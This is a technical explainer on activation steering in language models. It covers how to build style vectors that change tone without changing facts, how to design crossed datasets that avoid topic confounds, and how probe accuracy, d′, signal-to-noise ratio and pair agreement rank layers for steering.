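# Separability of style and factual content across transformer layers, and choosing where to steer

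## Style, facts and the layers of a language model

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in a stack of layers. In activation steering, researchers add a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs. This can make its answers more formal, cheerful or Shakespearean without retraining. The same activations also encode what the text is about, so a vector meant to change the tone can also change the content. For example, steering a customer-service assistant toward friendliness might make it quote the wrong order number.

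Anyone who steers a model has to choose a layer at which to add the steering vector. Researchers can measure how separable different styles are in each layer's activations and how much style and facts overlap there. Published results conflict on whether these measurements help in choosing where to steer.

### One token's path through the layers

Suppose the prompt is "Where is order 48213?" The model looks up the prompt's last token, the question mark, in a table called the embedding matrix and retrieves a vector. This vector has 4,096 numbers in Alpaca-7B, the model that Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues steered in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models* (2024). It is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues,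 2021) describes the residual stream of a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, as simply the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added.

Each layer writes twice. Its attention block brings in information from other positions: it assigns a weight to each token so far, transforms those tokens' vectors, and adds the weighted sum to the current vector. This is how the digits 48213 can reach the question mark at all. The feed-forward block then works on the one position alone. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes the result through a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds what comes out. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the full equations. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token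 Prediction in Large Language Models*, compress them into a single line, which in words is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output(ℓ) + feed-forward output(ℓ)

where ℓ is the number of the layer. After the last layer the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, also called the output projection. This yields one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text, and the process starts again.

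Each layer adds its output to the stream, and a vector that an experimenter adds enters the same way. Elhage and colleagues also point out that different layers can write to different subspaces (sets of directions) of the stream, and that what a layer writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it. So the same vector could in principle carry tone and order number in separate subspaces, though the architecture doesn't require them to be separate.

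Models vary in depth. GPT-3 has 96 layers, while the three models in Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, have 28, 32 and 36. To compare them, researchers use normalised depth, which expresses a layer's position as a fraction from 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last. Counting from zero, layer 20 sits at 20/27 = 0.74 in the 28-layer model and at 20/35 = 0.57 in the 36-layer one. Layer numbering can also differ for the same model. Konen and colleagues count 33 layers in Alpaca-7B, whose architecture has 32, presumably because they include the embedding. The difference doesn't matter for a claim about "the middle layers", but someone who copies a layer number into code could select the wrong layer.

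### Style, and three kinds of fact

Here is one message written twice:

- "We regret to inform you that order 48213 will not arrive before Friday."
- "Sorry, order 48213 won't get to you till Friday!"

Two texts can state the same facts but differ in style, which is how they express the message. *Text Style Transfer* (2024), an overview of the older field of rewriting texts in a new style, similarly defines the task as controlling attributes such as politeness or formality while preserving the content that does not depend on them.

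That works well for formality but less well for sentiment, which the same field also treats as a style. "The soup was cold" has no positive version that still reports cold soup. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) says the field has no agreed definition of style, and argues that an attribute cannot be a proper goal for style transfer if changing it means losing content. This matters for steering because many experiments use sentiment or emotion as their example. Konen and colleagues, for instance, treat positive and negative reviews, six emotions, and Shakespearean versus modern English all as styles. When a sentiment vector changes what a model claims about the soup, some of that change is what the experimenter asked for.

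"Factual content" is also a loose term, and it covers at least three things.

Details given in the prompt are the plainest. The number 48213 appears in the customer's message, and the model has to reproduce it.

The model recalls other facts from training. If the prompt says the parcel left Rotterdam and the customer asks which country that is in, the answer has to come from the model's weights. One of Konen and colleagues' test prompts, "Who painted the Mona Lisa?", requires this kind of recall.

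Finally, there is the truth of a statement, whoever supplied it. "Rotterdam is in Belgium" is false in any register. *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of style steering that damages truth. Asked which birds can add numbers as well as humans, a model steered toward Shakespearean English produced a garbled archaic sentence about fowls that can add as well as man. The correct answer, that no birds are known to, is easy to give in the same style.

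A model could keep the order number and still get the country wrong, so anyone claiming that steering "preserves facts" needs to specify which facts. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses TruthfulQA to test truth and PopQA to test recalled facts. Neither question set tests whether a model retains a number the user has just typed. An order number has to arrive from an earlier position through attention, whereas Ferrando and colleagues report that researchers have likened the feed-forward blocks to a memory in which patterns look up stored values. Steering may therefore affect copied numbers and recalled facts differently, but separate tests are needed to show whether it does.

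### Reading a style, and adding one

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the activations from one layer and predicts a label, such as formal or informal. It computes a score w·h + b, where h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights and b is a constant, and predicts "formal" if the score is above zero. Training on labelled texts sets w and b without changing the language model.

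A difference-of-means vector needs no training. Run some formal and some informal texts through the model, average the activations of each group at the chosen layer, and subtract:

v = mean(formal) − mean(informal)

Konen and colleagues build their activation-based style vectors this way, with the average of all the other styles in a category as the thing to subtract. To steer, one adds the vector during generation:

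h′ = h + αv

Here α is the steering strength.

This example uses activations of two numbers instead of 4,096. Four informal texts have activations (−1, 1), (3, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 2), and four formal ones have (3, 3), (7, 3), (5, 2) and (5, 4). The means are (1, 1) and (5, 3), so v = (4, 2). A probe that takes the first number plus twice the second, minus 7, classifies all eight correctly. The informal texts score −6 or −2, and the formal ones score 2 or 6. Steering the informal text at (1, 2) with α = 0.5 moves it to (1, 2) + 0.5 × (4, 2) = (3, 3) and raises its score from −2 to 2. With α = 10 it would land at (41, 22), far from every text in the sample. Similarly, Konen and colleagues found that too large a strength sometimes made real models produce nonsense.

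The probe's weights, (1, 2), point in a different direction from the steering vector, v = (4, 2). Texts of the same style scatter twice as widely along the first number as along the second, so the probe gives the second more weight, while the difference of means doesn't account for scatter. Sadeghi and Becker compared both kinds of direction in three models, at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, so the gap depends on the concept.

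The length of the residual-stream vector h varies between models and layers, so the same steering strength α can make a small change in one place and a large one in another. Sadeghi and Becker, like Wang and colleagues, therefore scale the vector they add in proportion to the length of h.

### Three questions that get run together

With these tools one can ask, about any layer:

1. Separability: can a classifier tell the two styles apart from the activations at this layer?
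2. Disentanglement: is style independent of factual content here, so that the style could change without any change in how the layer represents the order number?
3. Steering: if someone adds a style vector here, does the output change its style and keep its facts?

People often answer the question about separability and act as though they had answered the one about steering.

Separability does not guarantee disentanglement. In the two-number example the probe is perfect, but suppose the later layers also use the second number to settle the delivery day, Friday. The style vector raises that number by 1 at α = 0.5, so it may change both the formality and the day. The probe's score doesn't measure this, because the probe only had to sort texts by style. Shen and colleagues report a real case of such overlap. Some attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) are sensitive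 to both style and truth, and in those heads the style and truth directions lie closer to the same line than in other heads.

Steering can fail for a few reasons even at a layer that passes both tests, where the styles are well separated and the facts lie elsewhere.

A probe may find information that the model never uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) made this point early with synthetic data in which the probed property was random noise. Probes still recovered it from the models' activations well above chance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, notes that the same can happen in language models, because activations can hold leftovers of earlier processing that no later computation uses, and a probe finds these as readily as anything else.

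Later layers may also undo the change. Moving the steered text in the example to (3, 3) flips its probe score at that layer by simple arithmetic, even if the output stays the same. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports almost exactly this. Steering with the probe weights at a single layer, where the probes performed close to their best, had an effect at that layer, but the effect faded within a few layers and the model's behaviour did not change. Steering over a range of layers did affect the output.

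Later layers may also mix style and facts that were separate at an earlier layer, because the computation in between is nonlinear and can derive facts from style. A model that learned from human writing could well give different answers in different registers, because people do. If so, even a vector that encodes only style, added at a layer where style and facts are separate, would change some facts in the output. Such a change is called a factual side effect, and detecting it requires checking the output.

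Wang and colleagues tested whether the layer where a style is easiest to detect is also a good place to steer it, using emotion as the style. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that handles text, sound and images, probes trained on sound or images and tested on text did best at layer 27, the last. Adding a "joy" vector there raised a classifier's joy score for the generated text by 0.02, the same as a random vector of equal size. This makes sense because only the output projection comes after the last layer, leaving little computation through which the vector can affect the text. The paper reports a gap of about 26 times, but this compares layer 27 alone with four layers steered together. A fairer comparison is with layer 18 alone, where the score rose by 0.15 with a margin of error that just reaches zero. The best layer for detecting emotion was clearly a bad layer for steering it, but it is much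 less certain how much better another single layer would be.

A steering experiment may succeed in changing style without showing whether the answers stayed correct. Konen and colleagues state that good probe results do not show that a vector can steer, and they tested their vectors on 49 open-ended prompts and 50 factual ones. Sentiment barely moved on the factual prompts. But a sentiment classifier scores a cheerful answer the same whether it is right or wrong, so this result is little evidence that the answers stayed correct.

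### Why a cheap answer would be welcome

The direct way to choose where to steer is a layer sweep, which means adding the vector at each layer in turn, generating text and judging it. The вector's strength has to vary too, since a vector that does nothing at one strength may ruin the text at another. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) tuned both layer and strength in their early experiments for *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. Testing six strengths on 100 prompts at every layer of a 32-layer model takes 19,200 generations for one style, and a person or an automated checker then has to check the facts in each.

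So people test less thoroughly. *DimSteer* (2026), a prototype writing tool with automatically discovered style controls, tested six layers with four prompts and three style axes, for a total of 72 combinations, each steered in both directions. No layer was best in every case, but layers 18 to 24 gave the most consistent results, and the paper chose layer 21. It treats this choice as calibration for one model, which seems right given that it used only four prompts.

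Measuring activations is much faster, because a single pass of a text through the model yields the activations at every layer. Konen and colleagues needed at most 8 hours per dataset to record theirs. They also tried training steering vectors by optimisation, which took 150 hours for each of two datasets even when restricted to three layers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes a score to predict whether steering will work for a concept and at which layer. The score is based on the logit lens, which applies the output projection to an intermediate layer to see which token the model would predict from that layer. Computing the score takes one pass per prompt, and the paper reports a saving of about 30 times over a brute-force search for a 32-layer model.

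Savings on that scale make choosing a layer by measurement appealing. This approach assumes that a layer where the style is easy to read is also one where adding that style changes the tone without changing 48213.

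## Building texts in which style and facts vary separately

A probe uses any feature of its training texts that predicts the label. If the formal examples are letters from banks and the informal ones are messages about football, a probe can score well by detecting banking. A difference of means has the same weakness, because it contains every average difference between the groups. A layer profile built on such texts might show where the model detects banking, and someone could then mistakenly pick that layer for steering formality.

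The remedy is a crossed design, in which every fact appears in every style:

| Fact | Formal | Informal | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 48213 will come on Friday at the earliest | We regret to inform you that order 48213 will not arrive before Friday. | Sorry, order 48213 won't get to you till Friday! | training |
| Order 70956 left Rotterdam on Monday | We dispatched order 70956 from Rotterdam on Monday. | Order 70956 headed out of Rotterdam on Monday! | training |
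| Order 31877 qualifies for a full refund | Order 31877 is eligible for a full refund. | Good news, you can get all your money back on order 31877! | testing |

In this grid, the fact doesn't predict the style. Training and test texts are split by fact, so both versions of a message go to the same side. If a probe trained only on the first two orders still classifies the style of the refund messages correctly, it relies on something that doesn't depend on a particular order. The same grid works for probes that predict facts, which are trained on formal messages and tested on informal ones.

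Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, measured what happens as a corpus departs from this design. They used English Bible translations, which express the same verses in different styles, and varied how many passages the styles shared. They define overlap as

overlap = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S)

where H(S) is the uncertainty about a text's style, in bits, and I(C; S) is the part of it that disappears once one knows which passage the text is. Overlap is 0 if each style has its own passages and 1 if all styles share the same ones. With two translations and no overlap, a classifier scored 94.9% on test texts divided in the same way. On test texts with full overlap it scored 55.3%, where guessing gives 50%. Classifiers trained at full overlap scored between 86% and 89% on every test set. Training at an overlap of 0.8 gave the same 86.7% on the fully shared texts as training at 1, so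 a few empty cells in the grid may do little harm.

These classifiers were fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa, an older model that encodes text rather than generating it. A linear probe on a frozen language model is less flexible, so its drop could be smaller or larger. The problem will not show up on a test set that has the same bias as the training set.

### What a lopsided corpus does to the vector

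Suppose a layer has one axis for style and one for topic. Formal texts sit at 1 on the style axis and informal texts at 0. Texts about finance sit at 1 on the topic axis and all others at 0. If 80% of the formal texts and 20% of the informal ones concern finance, the group means are (1, 0.8) and (0, 0.2), and the difference of means is

v = (1, 0.8) − (0, 0.2) = (1, 0.6)

The cosine between v and the pure style axis is 1/√(1² + 0.6²), or about 0.86. Steering with v by one full unit of style also moves the text 0.6 of the way toward finance, even though the cosine seems close to 1. A message about a late parcel might start to mention accounts and charges. If the topic axis were three times as long as the style axis, v would be (1, 1.8) and the cosine would fall to 0.49.

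The imbalance also inflates probe scores. Guessing "formal" for every finance text is right 80% of the time, so a layer that encodes topic but no style can still give a probe 80% accuracy. On a crossed test set, that probe would score 50%. With topic as the content, this corpus has an overlap of 0.72 by the formula above, so even an overlap that high can inflate probe accuracy by 30 percentage points.

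Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced such a confound in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They built steering vectors for ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, using training sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic. The cosine between the vector and the topic direction reached 0.849, compared with 0.51 in the two-axis example, and the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Subtracting the vector's component along the topic direction raised the score to 0.583, but this requires topic labels. Their own method scored 0.543 without topic labels. It keeps only directions along which the target concept's activations vary more than those of the other concepts.

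### Rewrites or found texts

Unpaired corpora, such as business letters and chat logs, are plentiful and natural, but they differ in topic, length and audience as well as style. Prompts written as pairs can have the same problem. In a formality pair from *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), one prompt asks for a professional email about quarterly performance and the other for a text to a friend about how the quarter went, so the genre and the reader change along with the formality.

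The usual way to produce the same content in different styles is to have a language model rewrite each text. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) ask the model to change one aspect at a time, such as tone, diction or sentence structure, while keeping the meaning. They find that this isolates tone and vocabulary reliably, but that rewrites of structure and perspective tend to change other aspects too. *VSPO* (2026) starts from the steered model's own replies and has a stronger model rewrite each in two opposite directions. Because the same model rewrites both versions, traces of the rewriting should largely cancel. For an existing corpus in a single style, *RT-SFT* (2026) makes neutral counterparts by translating each text into another language and back, which tends to replace distinctive phrasing with generic phrasing.

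Prompts for rewriting text can also define style too narrowly. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to build pairs from 20,000 news headlines, some with the same content in different styles and others with the same style but different content. The prompt meant to preserve style mostly preserved grammatical structure, and the "style" the system then learned was mostly that structure.

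Rewrites can also alter the facts. "Not before Friday" easily becomes "on Friday", and then style and delivery date vary together again. A script can check that the order number is unchanged, but a person or a second model has to check the rest. Another option is to write the pairs with placeholders instead of names and numbers, as *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization for Style-Controllable and Fact-Preserving Generation in Agentic Conversational AI* (2026) does.

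Length should be controlled separately because formal versions are often longer. One can request rewrites within 10% of the original length, then check how well a classifier predicts style from length alone. Length also distorts the scoring of outputs. Tran and colleagues compared their method with TinyStyler, a trained style-transfer model whose outputs on short texts were 2.3 to 4.4 times as long as the source. They point out that the scores are hard to compare because longer outputs contain more text for automatic style measures to match. They also measure how many words an output shares with the example of the target style, because simple prompting got high style scores by copying the example.

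Vocabulary is harder to control because word choice is part of style. The aim is only to prevent one or two words from being enough to tell the styles apart. If every formal message contains "regret", the probe may detect only that word. Holding out phrasings as well as facts tests for this. For example, a probe trained on formal messages that open with "We regret" can be tested on formal messages without that phrase.

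### Which activations to record

A probe usually needs one activation vector per text. The common choices are the last token's vector and the average over all tokens.

The two messages about order 48213 show a danger of using the last token. One ends in a full stop and the other in an exclamation mark, so a last-token probe could separate them from the embedding alone, before any layer has run. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), which steers a model toward particular languages, finds that averaging over tokens works better than using the last one and suggests that punctuation at the end of a text is one reason. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) found that vectors for personal values steered more strongly when averaged over the whole reply than when taken from its first, middle or last five tokens.

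Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*, report a large difference between using averaged and last-token activations to steer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct toward complex or simple explanations. With averaged activations, GPT-4.1 rated the difficulty of the answers at 8.42 out of 10 when steered toward complex and 2.77 when steered toward simple. With last-token activations, the ratings were 4.26 and 4.73, so the answers steered toward complex were rated slightly easier than those steered toward simple.

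A single token can still work well if it is the right one. In chat models, a few formatting markers separate the user's message from the assistant's reply. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) took vectors for moods from these markers. Steering succeeded about 73% of the time with vectors from one marker and 99% of the time with vectors from the marker two tokens later. These positions may work better than the last word of an arbitrary text because the model has read the whole prompt and is about to answer. For measuring style in finished texts, averaging seems the safer default.

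Whether the model is reading someone else's text or writing its own also matters. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives a model the same user prompt under two contrasting system prompts (standing instructions that precede the conversation) and averages the activations over each reply. Its system prompts contrast aligned and malicious behaviour, but "answer formally" and "answer casually" would work the same way. The activations then come from the model generating text, which is also when steering will be applied. However, this method doesn't control the content of the replies, so the casual one may leave out facts that the formal one includes. The instruction is also still in the context, so a probe could detect the instruction instead of the style of the reply. Running the finished replies through the model again without the instruction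 avoids this.

Taking all the texts from one source, either people or the model, is better than mixing the two. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) subtracts the average activation on a model's own answers from the average on reference answers written by others, and uses the difference as a direction. If people write the formal texts and the model writes the informal ones, that direction becomes part of the formality vector.

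### Taking the content out of a style vector

When the style belongs to one person, there is no grid, only the texts that person happened to write. StyleVector, the method of Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, creates the missing neutral versions. Each text yᵢ by a user answers some input xᵢ, such as an article that needs a headline. GPT-3.5 answers the same input, which gives a neutral reply ŷᵢ. Llama-2-7B-chat, the model to be steered, then reads the input followed by each version, and the style vector at a layer is the average difference between the last-token activations h:

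s = (1/n) Σ [h(xᵢ, yᵢ) − h(xᵢ, ŷᵢ)]

The method then steers with s at one layer, on every new token. Zhang and colleagues scored the outputs by ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words shared with the user's own text. The score rose from 0.109 to 0.137 for scholarly titles and from 0.251 to 0.283 for tweets. For abstracts it barely changed, from 0.2056 to 0.2060.

Every pair compares a person's writing with a machine's, so s also contains whatever distinguishes human from machine writing in general. The same applies to the paper's probes, which distinguished users' texts from generated ones at every layer with an AUC above 0.85 (the chance that the probe ranks a random user text above a random generated one). A detector of machine-written text might do as well without any information about individual users. Subtracting the average of all users' vectors would remove this common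 part, along with any style that the users share.

The content match is also loose, because the two texts share only what the input specifies. When GPT-3.5 writes a Reddit post from a short summary, it has to invent details that differ from those in the user's post. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (Popp, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tightens the match for scientific abstracts by having the model write its neutral version from a detailed outline of the same paper. It also shows how much content can affect a style score. Its authorship classifier identified the author of 53.2% of real abstracts and 31.0% of neutral abstracts that the model had written about the same papers, compared with 0.5% expected from guessing. ROUGE-L has a similar problem, since an output can share words with the user's text because it has the right content.

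Causal-Steer avoids the need for matched texts by changing the model instead. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weight matrices. One LoRA trains on formal texts and another on informal texts, with a loss that pulls representations of the same style together and pushes different styles apart. The same text d then goes through the model with and without the formal LoRA, and the method subtracts the averaged outputs of the feed-forward blocks:

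Δv = f(formal model, d) − f(base model, d)

Since d is identical in both runs, its content should mostly cancel. The method does the same with the informal LoRA, reverses the sign of those differences and pools them all. It keeps the eight directions along which the pooled differences vary most and takes their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, which is less sensitive to outliers than a mean. In the formality test, GPT-4.1 rated the formality of the outputs 8.61 out of 10 when steered up and 2.22 when steered down. A plain difference of averaged activations gave 6.83 and 2.30.

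But using the same input removes only the content of d. If 80% of the formal training texts concern finance, the formal LoRA can learn finance as well as formality, because either one lowers the loss by helping to distinguish the two groups. The formality experiment did not test this, because its training data came from 16,000 parallel sentence pairs. Averaging over tokens also contributed far more to the method's strength than the contrast between the two runs, since the difficulty ratings without that contrast were still 7.90 for complex answers and 2.85 for simple ones.

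In the experiment on complexity, the facts may also have changed along with the style. Ratings for scientific accuracy were 8.59 for complex answers and 6.85 for simple ones in the Qwen model, and 7.44 and 4.06 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Simplifying an explanation usually means leaving things out, so some of this gap may come from the task itself. The formality test did not rate accuracy.

SteerX, which Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025) present in *SteerX*, filters the user's texts before computing a vector. For each token in one of the texts, a small language model estimates the token's probability twice, once with the user's other texts in the context and once without them:

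Δ = log p(token | other texts, task) − log p(token | task)

SteerX attributes a token to the user's preferences if its Δ is above a threshold (1.0 for product reviews). With natural logarithms, a Δ of 1 means the other texts make the token about 2.7 times as likely. A larger model turns the selected tokens into a fluent description of the user's habits. SteerX then averages two differences: the user's text minus a neutral reply, as in StyleVector, and the description minus the neutral reply.

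The gains over StyleVector are small. On METEOR, another measure of word overlap, the score for reviews rose from 0.2099 to 0.2140 with an 8-billion-parameter model and fell from 0.2199 to 0.2191 with a 14-billion-parameter one. The score for Reddit posts rose slightly with both models.

The filter also keeps topical words, which is a more basic problem for separating style from facts. If someone always writes about dividends, the other texts make "dividend" more likely, and SteerX keeps it. SteerX makes this worse by using the two past texts most similar in meaning to the current request. Keeping topical words suits Zhao and colleagues, who want to capture preferences, including favourite subjects, but not someone who wants to change only the tone. The description also introduces a new difference, because a sentence about how a user writes reviews is not a review in that user's style. In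 the Reddit experiments, the description's difference had 90% of the weight.

A small crossed set of texts, covering two topics in both styles, can check a style vector from any of these methods. Subtracting one topic's mean activation from the other's cancels the styles and leaves a topic direction. At the layer in question, the cosine between this direction and the style vector should be near zero. A high value shows topic contamination in the style vector before anyone generates text, but a low value rules it out only for those two topics.

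## Measuring separability at each layer

A crossed set of texts gives one activation vector per text at every layer. A separability measure turns those vectors into one number per layer, and plotting the numbers against depth gives a layer profile. Two measures can rank the layers differently because each leaves out something the other includes.

### Probe accuracy and AUC

The most common measure is the accuracy of a linear probe on texts about facts that were not in its training set:

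accuracy = correctly classified test texts / all test texts

Accuracy depends on the probe's threshold as well as its direction. In the earlier two-number example, the probe scored informal texts −6 or −2 and formal ones 2 or 6, with the threshold at zero. If a new batch of longer texts all scored 7 points higher, the informal ones would score 1 or 5 and the formal ones 9 or 13. The probe would label everything formal, and its accuracy would drop to 50%. AUC would stay at 1 because it depends only on how the texts are ranked, and every formal text would still score above every informal one. AUC is arguably the better choice for steering, since a steering vector has a direction but no threshold.

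Both measures stop being useful when the task is too easy. If every layer from the third upward reaches 99%, the scores can't help anyone choose among those layers. Small test sets also make layers hard to compare. With 100 test texts, the difference between 92% and 89% is only three texts, so which of 32 layers scores highest depends partly on luck.

Accuracy on the training texts is uninformative when there are fewer texts than dimensions. A probe on 4,096 numbers has 4,097 adjustable values, the weights w and the constant b. It classifies n texts perfectly if these values solve n equations of the form w·h + b = 1 or −1, where h is the activations for one text. With up to 4,097 texts, these equations have a solution for almost any set of activations, whatever the labels. A probe trained on 200 texts can therefore classify all 200 correctly even if their labels were assigned by coin toss.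 Datasets with fewer texts than dimensions are common. For example, the emotion study by Wang and colleagues had 125 texts, 25 for each of five emotions, and activations of 3,584 numbers.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy comes from memorising. Their probes predicted a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave each word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe could learn this only by memorising words one at a time. They define

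selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was only 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26.0. The hidden layer added almost nothing except the capacity to memorise, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

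ELMo's two layers also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so the probe can use it as a shortcut.

For this to work with style, the random labels must attach to something that recurs in the test set. If every message gets its own random label, the control probe will score about 50% on new messages at every layer. Selectivity is then accuracy minus about 50 points, so it ranks the layers in the same order as accuracy does. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) permutes the labels ten times and averages the results, which gives a good estimate of the chance level but doesn't solve this problem.

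Shuffling labels within groups is more informative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning would work when patched into another run. Activations from early positions worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the paper shuffled labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes' AUC was still higher than the control probes' by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

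For style, the groups could be length bands. Suppose 80% of long messages and 20% of short ones are formal. Shuffling the labels within each band preserves these shares, so a control probe that detects only length will still score 80%. If the real probe scores 92%, only the remaining 12 points require information beyond length.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, high selectivity indicates that the activations encode the target property. This inference is unreliable for style because fully random labels are unrelated to everything, including topic, so a probe that detects a topic such as banking instead of formality will also look highly selective. Low selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reads out a property by prompting the model. The method scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, which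 would have made it the least selective method in the comparison. The paper's other tests had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that activations cannot encode a control task if its labels are random. Labels that depend on word identity can be read from any activations that encode word identity.

### Separation along the steering vector

A probe can use any direction, but steering by difference of means uses only v. The discriminability index d′ measures how well the two groups separate along that one line:

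d′ = |mean(P⁺) − mean(P⁻)| / √(½(var(P⁺) + var(P⁻)))

Here P⁺ and P⁻ are the positions of the formal and informal texts along v. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) scales these positions so that the two means lie at −1 and +1. The numerator is then always 2, and d′ depends only on how widely each group spreads around its mean. A spread of 0.65 gives a d′ of about 3.1.

In the two-number example, d′ is 20/√34, or about 3.4, along v = (4, 2). It is 4 along the probe's weights, (1, 2), which account for scatter. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard classification method, computes such weights directly as w = Σ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance matrix within the groups. Each group has a variance of 2 in the first number and 0.5 in the second, so w = (4/2, 2/0.5) = (2, 4), the same direction as (1, 2).

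The gap can be much larger. If the first number scattered ten times as widely, d′ would fall to 0.35 along v but would still be 2.8 along the best direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) illustrates the same situation with two groups that overlap heavily along the difference of means, although a linear classifier separates them fairly well. At such a layer, a high probe score does not predict what adding v would do.

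Hundia and colleagues compute d′ from the same activations that produced v, which takes no extra work but makes d′ too high. With 100 texts per group, random labels, and 4,096 independent dimensions of variance 1, the two means will differ by about √(2 × 4,096/100), or 9, by chance. The spread along that difference is about 1, so d′ will be near 9 even though the groups don't really differ. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, which reduces the inflation, but computing v from half of the facts and d′ from the other half is still safer.

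### Signal-to-noise ratio

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, use a measure that counts the noise in every dimension:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

The numerator is the squared distance between the group means. Each trace, Tr, is the total variance of one group over all dimensions.

Suppose the means of two groups differ by 4 along a style axis, and each group has a variance of 1 on that axis and 9 on another. The total variance is 10 per group, so the ratio of the squared distance between means to the summed variance of both groups is 16/20 = 0.8. Now add 98 dimensions unrelated to style, each with a variance of 1. The ratio falls to 16/216, or about 0.07, while d′ along the style axis stays at 4.

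It might seem wrong to penalise a layer for noise that has nothing to do with style. But v is an estimate from a limited number of texts, and every noisy dimension adds some error to it. With n independent texts per group, the cosine between the estimated vector and the true one is roughly

cos² ≈ n·SNR / (n·SNR + 1)

With 50 texts per group, the cosine is 0.99 at a ratio of 0.8 and 0.89 at a ratio of 0.07. So the ratio shows how well a sample of a given size determines v. Pairs of texts about the same fact give a higher cosine than this formula predicts, because much of their shared content cancels.

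This probably explains Bhattarai and Alhanai's result with artificial activations. They built each activation as a sum of known feature directions and made one feature differ between the groups. Across 6,000 runs of 400 pairs each, they varied the number of dimensions, the number of active features, the overlap between directions and the size of the difference. The ratio's rank correlation was 0.91 with the cosine between v and the true direction, −0.33 with the number of active features, and about zero with the overlap between directions.

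In those artificial data, the other features were unrelated to the label. When they are related, the ratio can rise as the vector gets worse. In the earlier lopsided corpus, 80% of the formal texts and 20% of the informal ones concerned finance. If half of each group concerned finance instead, and the variance along the style axis were 0.1 within each group, the ratio would be 1.4. With the same variance and the 80/20 split, the ratio rises to 2.6, although the cosine between v and the style axis drops from 1 to 0.86.

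The ratio is also above zero when labels are random. It is then about 1/n for n texts per group, or 0.02 for 50 texts, so a ratio of 0.07 is weaker evidence of separability with 50 texts per group than with 500.

### Agreement between pairs

If formality is a single direction at some layer, making any message formal should shift its activation in roughly the same way. To check this, one can take the difference within each pair and average its cosine with v:

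agreement = (1/n) Σ cos(v, hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

The pairing can affect the agreement but not v. Matching each formal message with an informal one about a different order leaves the group means unchanged but usually lowers the agreement, because the differences then include content.

Irrelevant noise lowers the agreement just as it lowers the signal-to-noise ratio. In the example with 98 extra dimensions, the agreement falls from about 0.75 to 0.26 if the noise is normally distributed and independent in the two texts of a pair. A low value therefore doesn't prove that the style difference varies from pair to pair. A high value may come mostly from a shared difference in final punctuation. Since every pair contributes to v, even pure noise gives an agreement of about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 pairs.

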